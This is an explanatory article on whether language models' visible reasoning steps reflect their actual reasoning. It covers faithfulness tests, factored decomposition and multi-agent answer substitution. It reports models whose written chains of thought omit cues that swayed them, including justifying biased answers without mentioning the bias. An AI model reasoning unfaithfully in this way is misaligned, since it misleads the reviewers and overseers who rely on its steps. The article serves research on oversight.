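# Guided Reasoning Pipelines: How Helper Models and Human Experts Make a Language Model's Steps Visible, and Whether Those Steps Are Its Reasoning

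## What a guided pipeline is and what its visible steps could tell us

A guided reasoning pipeline answers a question through a fixed sequence of model calls, tool calls or human reviews, with later stages using the output of earlier ones. Developers build these pipelines around language models for grading, fact-checking, medical questions and code, mostly so that a person can inspect how an answer was produced and step in where something looks wrong. The visible steps are any intermediate outputs that a person can read or look at, such as a sentence of reasoning, the answer to a sub-question, a checklist entry or a crop from an image. Whether those steps are also the model's reasoning is a separate question that is hard to test.

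### The parts, and one question passing through them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a large body of writing sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that govern its output, and further training makes it follow instructions. After that the parameters stay fixed, and a user steers the model through the prompt, the text that precedes its output. The context is all the text and images available to the model during one call, including what it has written so far. Only the parameters and the context can affect the output, so a correction that a reviewer types into a different window has no effect until the pipeline copies it into the context.

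A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity to experiments in 2022, in which prompting GPT-3 for intermediate steps raised its accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 15.6% to 46.9%. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the mechanism is the same today. Each sentence joins the context, and later sentences can build on it.

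Tools are programs that a model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or an image cropper, and their output also enters the context. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action (such as a tool call or a message to another agent), receiving the result and choosing again. The steps may also be judged, and Plaat and colleagues list the model itself, an external program and a separate model as possible judges. A separate model in this role is a checker, and a person who reads, approves or corrects the steps is a reviewer.

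An algebra question from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, can show how these fit together. Among Huhulians, an invented people, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The model receives the question with five choices, writes that 24% of 30% is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, and picks (D), 7.2%. Suppose a checker then receives the question and the working in a fresh context and marks each sentence right or wrong. A reviewer reads the working and the marks, then either approves the answer or corrects a line and sends the working back.

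| Participant | Receives | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | The question, the choices, its own text so far | The checker's marks and the reviewer's correction, unless the pipeline returns them |
| Checker | The question, the choices, the written working | The internal activity of the answering model |
| Reviewer | The question, the written working, the checker's marks | The internal activity of either model |

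The right-hand column matters most. The model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, to produce each word, and neither judge can see them. The checker can establish from the text that 0.3 × 0.24 is 0.072, but not that this multiplication is why the model picked (D).

### Four properties that come apart

A step can be visible, it can be correct, and the answer can depend on it. The steps together can also be complete, meaning they leave out nothing that mattered. People easily confuse these four properties because a good human proof has all of them, but the television question is enough to show that any one can be missing while the other three are present.

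- Visibility fails if the interface deletes the working and shows the reviewer only "(D)". The working was right, the model used it and it was complete, but nobody can inspect it.
- Correctness fails if the model misreads the question, writes that 24% of all Huhulians own four sets, and picks (B), 24%, because of that line. The reviewer then has an exact record of a mistake.
- Dependence fails if the model's internal computation has already arrived at 7.2% before the first written sentence, and the text then repeats the same calculation. Nothing in the text is wrong or missing. Deleting it would still leave (D).
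- Completeness fails if the user has added a remark favouring (D), and the remark helps to tip the model away from (B). The multiplication is right, and the model needed it too, but the working never mentions the remark.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define the last two mathematically, using *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. The chain is necessary if *A* depends causally on *C*, so that disturbing the chain changes the answer. It is complete if the conditional mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is approximately 0, which means that once someone has read the chain, also knowing the prompt barely helps them predict the answer. The user's remark breaks this condition because a reader who knew about it could predict the answer better than someone who had read only the chain. They also add sufficiency, which holds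 when *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about the answer after reading the chain, is low. A vague or off-topic chain is not sufficient because it leaves the answer uncertain.

The three conditions are logically independent, and Jia and colleagues require all of them. Their completeness condition is narrower than the word suggests, because it concerns only information in the prompt. It could therefore miss a prejudice that training has left in the parameters and that pushes every answer the same way. The condition also holds trivially for a model whose outputs are uninformative.

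### Faithful, plausible, and merely supported

The standard terms for describing explanations are older than chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible when it convinces people. In their example of the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

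Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This complicates any pipeline with a human in it. Better decisions by users do not show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights have no connection with the model's computation. By the same argument, a physician's approval of some reasoning steps, or a rise in accuracy after review, is evidence that the steps are sound or useful to the physician, but not that they are faithful.

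A record of a model's reasoning can be faithful even when the reasoning is wrong, as an honest record of the misread television question would be. An instruction to models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a record can be unfaithful. It can state something that was not part of the true reasoning, or leave out something causally important. Completeness bears directly on the second failure. Dependence bears less directly on the first, because a text written after the answer was settled may still describe the process accurately. Lanham and colleagues concede this and claim only that there is no strong reason to believe such after-the-fact reasoning is faithful.

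"Faithful" also has a second meaning in work on text generation, where it traditionally describes output that the input supports (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2025). Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this meaning to reasoning steps in *FaithRL*. Their training method for questions that draw on several documents includes a verifier, which scores a step 1 if the knowledge in it falls within the evidence that the question requires, and 0 otherwise. This check is useful, but a model could recall the answer from training, write a series of steps that the documents happen to support, and score 1 on each of them. "Supported by the evidence" therefore describes what the verifier measures more accurately than "faithful" does.

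### Changing the steps

Experiments might establish whether the visible steps are faithful, even if reading them cannot. In an intervention test, researchers change a visible step, keep the rest fixed and check whether the answer changes as it should. Lanham and colleagues established the approach that later tests followed in a 2023 study of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, about four sentences long on average, and altered them in several ways, each meant to rule out one way the text could mislead.

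They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the answer is already the final one after sentence one, the remaining sentences probably had no part in it. They also had a model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In the television question 24% became 20%, the continuation arrived at 6%, which is not among the choices, and the model picked (C), 4.67%. (The correct 7.2% is in fact slightly nearer to 6%, so the answer followed the altered text to a place where even the altered arithmetic did not quite lead.)

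Two further changes tested less obvious possibilities. The first replaced the chain with rows of dots to test whether the model merely benefits from the extra computation that a longer text allows, and accuracy did not rise. The second reworded the chain to test whether the phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss, and accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks.

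How much the answers depended on the chain varied widely by task. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra set, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This dependence did not closely match how much the chain improved accuracy. On a set of logic problems, the chain added only about one percentage point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. These measurements are of a 2023 model, but the method is still used.

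If the answer changes when the text is edited, the text had some causal influence, but it may still be incomplete, since a remark in the prompt that the text never mentions may also have affected the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the planted mistake and corrected it later. A more basic limit is that Lanham and colleagues had no independent access to the model's real reasoning, so they could not tell whether their list of possible failures was exhaustive.

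Some researchers skip the edit and check only whether the steps agree with the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Chain* that this check is too weak because a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut from the question. They choose tasks in which the steps determine the answer by a fixed rule, such as a marking rubric whose items add up to a grade, so every edit implies exactly one correct new answer. Free-form reasoning seldom allows researchers to define so precisely how the answer should change.

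### Planting a cue

In the hidden-cue test, the experimenter adds a cue to the prompt that should be irrelevant but sways the answer, then checks whether the written steps mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, and *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes and adapts it. One version arranges the worked examples in the prompt so that the right choice is always (A). Another adds a remark in which the user favours a wrong choice. With the television question, the user might suggest (B), and a model that fails the test would write steps leading to 24% without mentioning the user's suggestion.

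Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that, in the original experiments, the always-(A) pattern lowered Claude 1.0's accuracy by a further 4.7 percentage points when the model wrote out its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues also found that models justified answers biased against demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

This design is useful because the experimenter knows one real cause of the answer, having planted the cue and compared the answers with and without it. If the answer switches to the cue and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out something that affected the answer. The test covers only planted causes, so a chain that mentions the cue may still omit others. Scoring is also a problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts only explicit mentions and acknowledges that its classifier may miss indirect ones.

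Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue against the usual conclusion that a chain of thought is unfaithful if it omits a cue that influenced the answer. A few sentences cannot list everything that influenced a computation spread over a whole network, so the chain may be incomplete even though the steps it contains are genuine. They support this with chains that fail the hidden-cue test but pass an intervention test. The distinction seems right, and it is why dependence and completeness should be treated separately. However, it is of limited help to a reviewer if the missing influence decided the answer.

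### Measuring the activity inside

Researchers with access to a model's activations can study those instead of relying on its text. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as which choice the model will give. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that it may be a leftover that no later computation uses.

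To find out what the model uses, researchers have to repeat the intervention test inside the network. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the activations from one input with those from another and see whether the output changes.

The timing of a probe also matters. At the end of a chain of thought, a probe may pick up only the sentences the model has just written, so *Why2Speak* (2026) does not treat agreement between such a probe and the stated reason as sufficient evidence that the reason existed beforehand. Earlier readings avoid this problem, and on easier questions the probes in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the final answer well before the text gave it. If a probe detected (D) before the model's first sentence about televisions, that would suggest that the model had its answer before it wrote the working,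 but it would not show how the model got to (D). Somov and colleagues also point out a practical drawback, which is that internal quantities rarely correspond to steps that a doctor or a teacher could correct.

The tests can also give different results for the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this to the tests' different assumptions, since nobody can observe the decision process directly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the measures themselves. They edited models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and checked whether existing measures could be used to distinguish them. All the measures they tried often failed to beat a random baseline.

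Jacovi and Goldberg argued that every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's computation. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs. On that view, a pipeline's steps might be a trustworthy account of how a model solves algebra problems but show almost nothing about how it answers school science questions.

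## Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

In an ordinary chain of thought, a misleading remark in the prompt stays in the context while the model writes every step, so it can influence all of them. Factored decomposition keeps the remark out of the context for most steps. The model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate context that does not contain the original question, and then combines the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested in 2023 whether this makes the visible steps more faithful. Factored decomposition scored best on all three of their main measures and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, but it is doubtful how much of the improvement reflects greater faithfulness.

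### One question, three methods

One worked example in the prompts asks for the maiden name of the wife of the player who has scored the most points in NBA history. The choices are (A) James, (B) Abdul-Jabbar, (C) Brinson and (D) Alcindor. This is a two-hop question, because the model must identify the player before it can look for his wife's name.

With ordinary chain of thought, the model writes that LeBron James holds the record, that his wife is Savannah Brinson and that her maiden name is therefore Brinson. Because the question and the answer choices are in the context throughout, a reader cannot tell whether the name "Brinson" in the second step came from what the model learned about the couple in training or whether seeing it among the choices helped.

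A second method, decomposition in one context, changes only the format. The model writes sub-questions and answers each in turn: who holds the record ("LeBron James"), what his wife's first name is ("Savannah"), and what her maiden name is ("Brinson"). It writes them all in a single output, with the original question and choices still visible.

Factored decomposition takes the same question through four stages:

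1. The model receives the question and the choices and lists three sub-questions: which player holds the record, who is the wife of (answer 1), and what is the maiden name of (answer 2).
2. The pipeline sends the first sub-question, the only one that does not depend on another answer, to the same model in a new context. That context holds general instructions and examples, but neither the original question nor the choices. The model answers "LeBron James".
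3. The pipeline returns this answer to the context where the model wrote the list. The model updates the list, so that the next sub-question becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", and may also delete or reword sub-questions. Answering and updating alternate until the model signals that it has enough information.
4. In a further context, the model receives the original question, the choices and all the sub-questions with their answers, and picks (C).

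The second stage works only if each sub-question makes sense by itself. The prompt therefore tells the model that someone else will see the sub-question without the original problem, and that it should never write "the teacher" without explaining which teacher. If a sub-question lacks necessary context, the answering call can return "Unknown". Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable sub-question instead of fixing it.

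### What the experiment found

The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 each from HotpotQA (multi-hop questions, restricted to those with yes/no answers), StrategyQA (questions that imply several reasoning steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). One model, an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, answered all of them. The prompts for all three methods contained the same 14 worked questions.

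| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change under a biasing cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The truncation score summarizes the cut-off test of Lanham and colleagues in one number. A curve shows how often the model, given only part of its reasoning, already gives the answer it gives with the full reasoning, plotted against the share of the reasoning kept. The score approximates the area between this curve and 100%. A higher score means the model needed more of the reasoning to reach its answer.

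The error test also follows Lanham and colleagues. One question asked whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. When the sub-answer about whether spiders eat such pests was changed to "no", the final answer became "no" too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that proportion holds for factored decomposition, where 33.6% of answers changed, then the answer changed in only about half of the cases where it should have.

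The middle column helps separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using separate contexts. Most of the increase in sensitivity to errors appears as soon as the model writes sub-questions and answers, even in one context. Sensitivity to truncation hardly changes until the contexts are separate. On the bias measure, decomposition in one context did worse than ordinary chain of thought, so listing sub-questions does not by itself protect against a misleading cue. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate single-context decomposition as more faithful overall than chain of thought, but this depends on rescaling the three measures and weighting them equally.

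The bias figures average two cues with very different effects. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context and 9.2 with factored decomposition. When the correct choice in every worked example was (A), the changes were −1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points, and the researchers attribute the gain to noise. The advantage of factored decomposition therefore comes mostly from its smaller drop in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer. With worked examples but no reasoning, that suggestion lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, less than with either method that reasons in one context.

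The prompts also differ, which complicates the comparison. In the final stage of factored decomposition, the prompt describes the sub-answers as carefully selected for accuracy and instructs the model to defer to them on all matters. The prompts for the other two methods only ask for the most likely answer based on the preceding text. An instruction to defer could make the model follow inserted errors more often and the user's suggestion less often, even without isolation. The experiment did not test this instruction in a single context, so the third column cannot show how much isolation contributed.

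### Where a bias can still enter

Suppose the user adds to the basketball question that they think the answer is (B), Abdul-Jabbar. In a chain of thought, the model can see this remark when it names the record holder, and the remark could bias it towards the wrong player. In factored decomposition, the call that names the record holder receives neither the remark nor the choices, so the remark cannot affect that answer unless the sub-question conveys it.

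But the stages that split the question and combine the answers still see the original question. A model influenced by the remark could ask about Abdul-Jabbar's wife from the start, and each isolated answer would be correct but irrelevant. It could also ask sensible sub-questions and ignore their answers at the end. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but expect it to have a smaller effect than bias in the reasoning itself.

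One of their samples shows how much these two stages can affect the answer, even without a planted cue. The question was when to watch out for vampires, and the choices included the correct answer, that vampires aren't real. The model began most of its sub-questions with "according to common folklore and mythology", and the last sub-answer was "during a new moon". This was not among the choices, so the model picked "in dark places". The wording of the sub-questions had directed the answers towards folklore, and no written step explained why the model went from a new moon to dark places.

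Sub-questions can also carry bias into the isolated contexts. The model is prompted to quote relevant passages in full so that each sub-question is self-contained. If the question compares two job applicants, a passage that describes their skills may also give their age and gender, and isolation cannot remove a prejudice that these details trigger. The same parameters produce every sub-answer, so a prejudice learned in training can affect each one.

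A supplementary test shows that a method can reduce bias without making the model's steps more faithful. Users introduced themselves with an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, then asked a related question. A model indifferent to the user's opinion would disagree about half the time. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of answers disagreed with the user, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. But the model openly reasoned about the user's views, so its stated steps could be faithful even when its answer matched those views. Factored decomposition probably produced more disagreement because the sub-questions were too poorly phrased for the model to infer what the user believed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore do not count the result as a gain in faithfulness.

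### A stricter design that hides the question

A year earlier, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) introduced a pipeline that closes one of these routes. It builds on *Selection-Inference* (2022) and starts from a supplied list of statements that contains the facts needed for the answer. A selection model receives the question and the list but can only output the labels of statements, so it can't invent facts. An inference model then receives the chosen statements without the question and writes a conclusion that follows from them. The conclusion is added to the list, and the cycle repeats.

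In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that runways are pathways for aircraft and that more pathways usually mean less congestion. The inference model concludes from these that more runways would reduce congestion. Another model decides whether the conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, that model matches the conclusion to one of the answer choices, this time without the question in its input. In factored decomposition, by contrast, the model receives the question again just before it answers.

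Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers depended on the supplied statements by replacing those statements with ones from an unrelated problem. The pipeline's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of a comparison model that wrote its proof and answer in one pass fell from 64.6% to 30.0%, so that model was apparently answering many questions from memory or by chance. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much more the pipeline depended on the statements, because only the pipeline could answer "Unknown".

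Creswell and Shanahan call reasoning "faithful" when the computation follows the structure of a valid logical argument, which is different from accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Their design makes it hard for the final answer to bypass the written conclusions, but a biased selection model could still select only the statements that favour one answer. The design also needs someone to supply the relevant facts, and it cannot guarantee that each inference is correct. Factored decomposition applies more widely because the model can recall facts itself, but this also gives the model more ways to be wrong.

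### Whether the scores measure faithfulness

The truncation and error tests measure how much the answer depends on the written steps. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, question how much such dependence reveals about faithfulness. They examined a simpler score from Lanham and colleagues for how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. After they corrected for models' preferences for particular answer letters, the score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74). A model that can answer correctly without written steps looks unfaithful on this score, even if the steps describe its reasoning well.

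Results across languages fit this explanation. On knowledge tasks, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) finds that sensitivity to inserted mistakes rises in languages with fewer resources, where a model presumably has less knowledge to fall back on. This matters less for the comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, because the same model answered the same questions with each method. But it does mean their percentages don't measure the share of reasoning that is faithful.

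Truncation can disrupt a prompt's format as well as its reasoning. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tested a multi-step prompt for questions where retrieved documents conflict with what the model knows. Cutting the prompt's later steps reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%, below the 44.7% that models averaged without any documents. This probably happened because the model could no longer complete the required output format. A similar disruption may have raised factored decomposition's truncation score, because an instruction to defer to a list of sub-answers makes little sense when most of the list is missing.

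The scores may be too low for other questions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model with several independent routes to an answer can lose one step and still give the same answer, even though it was using all of them. Factored decomposition often produces such routes, because the model tends to ask a separate sub-question about each answer choice and eliminate the wrong ones. Corrupting one sub-answer may leave enough information to identify the correct choice.

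Even an accurate measure of dependence would mix two kinds of influence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates a step's dependence on earlier text that supports its meaning from its dependence on other earlier text, and counts only the first as faithful. *RFEval* (2026) uses a different requirement, that the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position before and after an intervention. The vampire sample would probably fail this requirement because its last sub-answer does not match its final choice.

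For this one model, there is good evidence that the final answer depended more on the text under factored decomposition, but weaker evidence that the text gave a more complete account of the model's reasoning. The weaker evidence comes mainly from the suggested-answer test, where a user's remark had less effect but still lowered the model's score by 9.2 points. The model never mentioned the remark in the samples that the researchers inspected.

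### The price in accuracy

With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly. Chain of thought added 6.3 points and factored decomposition added 2.1, so answering sub-questions in separate contexts lost about two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning. Factored decomposition raised accuracy from 77.0% to 83.0% on HotpotQA and from 79.0% to 83.0% on StrategyQA, whose questions divide naturally into parts, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% on the elementary science questions.

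Some of the loss probably comes from badly phrased sub-questions, and some from answering each sub-question in isolation, which keeps out useful information from the original question as well as misleading remarks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not know whether this trade-off is permanent, but suggest that training models to decompose questions might reduce it.

How much the trade-off matters depends on how often the input is misleading. Subtracting the losses under a wrong suggestion from the original accuracies leaves factored decomposition at about 72.6% and chain of thought at about 64.7%. Factored decomposition would therefore be more accurate overall if more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion. This rough calculation ignores correct suggestions, which would presumably help chain of thought more. Chain of thought was the better choice for a user who wants accurate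 answers to neutral questions, and the case for isolation depends on the value of being able to inspect the steps.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It re-implements factored decomposition under the name "modular prompting" and tests it on Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B, using 100 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes.

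For each detail in a question, such as a person's age or behaviour, the study measured how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often it appeared as a reason in the model's explanations. The correlation between the two would be 1 if details appeared as reasons in proportion to their effect. Modular prompting raised it from 0.780 to 0.825 on Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.781 on Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.622 to 0.717 on Gemma-4-12B. The increases are in the expected direction but small, and the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. On Qwen3.5-27B, modular prompting also did not reduce the number of details that influenced the answer without appearing in the explanation.

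Luo and colleagues attribute this weakness to the splitting stage, where the model still sees the full input. To address it, they use a helper model to delete every detail that the original model did not give as a reason in its initial explanation. The original model then answers the shortened question in a new context. On Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6. Combining deletion with modular prompting gave the highest correlations on the two Qwen models, 0.890 and 0.843, though again with wide intervals. Deletion makes the answer conform to the explanation, so the final explanation may be more faithful without showing why the model gave its first answer. It also works poorly when the model gives different reasons each time, as Qwen3.5-9B often did.

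Other recent work gives reasons to test isolation on reasoning models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these models drift towards a user's view under pressure as much as comparable models without reasoning training, so they still have the problem that factored decomposition targets. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models produce shorter reasoning when they solve a problem beside an unrelated one or after earlier ones than when they solve it alone. Separate contexts might therefore help with sub-questions even when there is no bias to block.

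The size of any benefit is hard to predict from the 2023 results, because models differ widely in how much they depend on the written steps. With the multi-step prompt in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, sensitivity to an inserted mistake was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between −3% and +7% for three Claude models.

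## Agents that answer after reading one another's messages

Factored decomposition works by keeping text out of a model's context, but most systems with several agents copy one agent's output into another's context so that the second agent can use or correct it. The messages are visible steps that a reviewer can follow from agent to agent, except in some systems where agents exchange internal vectors instead of text. Researchers have examined single handoffs, in which one agent reviews another's draft, and debates, in which several agents revise their answers over several rounds. In both, a message can change the next answer through something other than the reasons it gives.

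### A draft and its receiver

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a handoff between two agents. The first agent drafts an answer with its reasoning, and the second, the receiver, reads this message and gives the final answer. The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages, DROP tests reading comprehension, and BIRD requires writing SQL database queries. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, wrote the messages. Its error rate ranged from 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD. The receivers were GPT-4o mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

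The researchers keep the receiver's evidence (the relevant passages or the database description) fixed while they change the message. They replace it with "N/A", show it as written, or have another model rewrite it to reach the opposite conclusion, which makes right messages wrong and wrong ones right. In one question, the receiver must choose which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. The passages describe Wang as a Hong Kong-born American and give Richter's birthplace as Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered Richter without a message, but Wang after reading a message that gave Wang as the answer.

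The value of a message is the receiver's accuracy with the message shown minus its accuracy with the message hidden. The researchers measured this with and without evidence. These are the accuracies of GPT-4o mini as the receiver, in percent:

| Benchmark | Neither | Message only | Evidence only | Evidence and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| LBMusique | 14.6 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 53.9 |
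| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 74.1 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| BIRD | 4.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |

Without evidence in the prompt, adding the message raised accuracy by 27 to 72 points. With evidence, the message helped much less, and on HotpotQA it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Adding evidence to a prompt that already contained the message changed accuracy by less than two points on every benchmark except BIRD, although evidence alone gave 72.9% accuracy on HotpotQA.

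### Right answers replaced by the sender's wrong ones

Gong and colleagues call the harmful pattern answer substitution. A receiver that would have answered correctly without the message instead gives the specific wrong answer in it. They ran each receiver three times on every question with the evidence but no message, and counted a question as solvable without a message if at least two of the three answers were right.

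Of the 3,750 pairings of a receiver with a question, 2,667 were solvable in this sense. In 297 of those (11.1%), showing the message turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32.0% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

These percentages understate the danger of a wrong message, because they also count questions where the message was right. On BIRD, 92 of the drafts were wrong. GPT-4o mini answered 17 of those 92 questions correctly by itself, but after reading the drafts it answered only 6 of the 17 correctly and none of the other 75.

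The researchers then audited 82 of the wrong answers and found that in 77 (94%) the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. If the message had only confused the receiver, matches should have been much rarer, at about 20% by chance even with just five plausible wrong answers per question. The audit covered every such case from five combinations of receiver and benchmark, four on HotpotQA and one on LBMusique, so the 94% may not hold for SQL queries.

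Messages also corrected many answers. On LBMusique, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11 of the 76 answers it could get right alone but gained 28 of the 84 it could not. Across receivers and benchmarks, the average value of a message to a receiver with evidence was −0.6 points (interval −4.1 to +3.3). A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the messages had almost no effect, but they had large effects in both directions.

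### Ruling out other explanations

Rewriting the message to reach the opposite conclusion moved accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested. On HotpotQA questions where the original message was wrong, GPT-4o mini scored 57.4% with no message, 37.0% with the original and 66.7% with the corrected version. Where the original was right, the model scored 90.8% with no message, 96.0% with the original and 57.0% with the corrupted version. The receiving model was therefore responding to the message's content, but the rewrites changed much of the argument along with the conclusion, so the test cannot separate their effects.

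Gong and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often receivers deferred to a message when the prompt attributed it to a teammate rather than to another source. They tested GPT-4o mini on 64 HotpotQA questions that it could solve alone and for which the message was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer on 17 questions when the prompt attributed the message to a teammate, 16 when the prompt called the source an unverified tool, 18 when the prompt named no source, and 1 when the message was hidden. It still switched on 16 when explicitly told that the evidence takes precedence over the draft, which suggests that adding a sentence to the prompt may not restore independent judgment. The other receivers also showed no detectable difference between labels, though Kimi K2.6 switched so rarely that the test could hardly have found one.

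A second look at a question might also change answers at random. In a matched comparison on HotpotQA, the receiver therefore reviewed its answer in both conditions but saw the message in only one. When the message was wrong, 47 answers across three receivers were right only without it, and 5 were right only with it. Letting the receiver commit to an answer before it saw the message did not help. Scoring yes/no answers differently reduced the effect but did not remove it.

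The wording of the HotpotQA prompt could still inflate the numbers. Under that prompt, the receiver must output its "original answer" unless it chooses to change it, but in the ordinary condition the receiver has not yet given an answer. The only answer in its context is the teammate's, which a model might reasonably copy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the highest rates of replaced answers occurred with the BIRD prompt, which includes a warning that the draft may be wrong and a request for corrections.

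### The cost of deleting messages

Because wrong messages do so much damage, a pipeline could try to delete them. On BIRD, hiding a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but hiding a right one lowered it by 20.7 points. Deletion therefore helps overall only if the detector that flags messages has high enough precision, meaning the share of flagged messages that are wrong. If the precision is *p*, the gains and losses balance when 10.9*p* = 20.7(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, deleting a wrong message gained only 1.7 points and deleting a right one lost 25.4, so the detector would need a precision above about 94%.

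Gong and colleagues also tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a simple checker that read both the message and the evidence. Its precision was 91.8% on BIRD, where most drafts were wrong, but 35.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most were right. Deleting the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0% on BIRD and lowered it from 74.2% to 73.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, although the uncertainty intervals are wide. Deletion helps most when the drafting agent is poor, but a developer might then do better to replace that agent.

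General warnings that the message may contain errors helped less than a warning that identified exactly where the message conflicted with the evidence, but writing the specific warning requires already knowing what is wrong. On all three benchmarks, giving the flagged questions to a second receiver without the message worked better than hiding the message from the original receiver, though much of that benefit came from the second receiver being a more capable model.

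### What a stage-by-stage record can locate

In a longer pipeline, even finding the stage that went wrong takes some work. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, saved the answer after every stage of a three-stage pipeline. A planner proposes an answer, an executor reads the proposal and solves the question, and a critic reads both answers and gives the final one. Comparing the saved answers with an answer key then shows where an answer improved or got worse:

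| Planner | Executor | Critic | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The executor repaired the answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The executor harmed the answer and the critic repaired it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The executor harmed the answer, and the error originates there |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The critic harmed the answer, and the error originates there |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The error originates with the planner |

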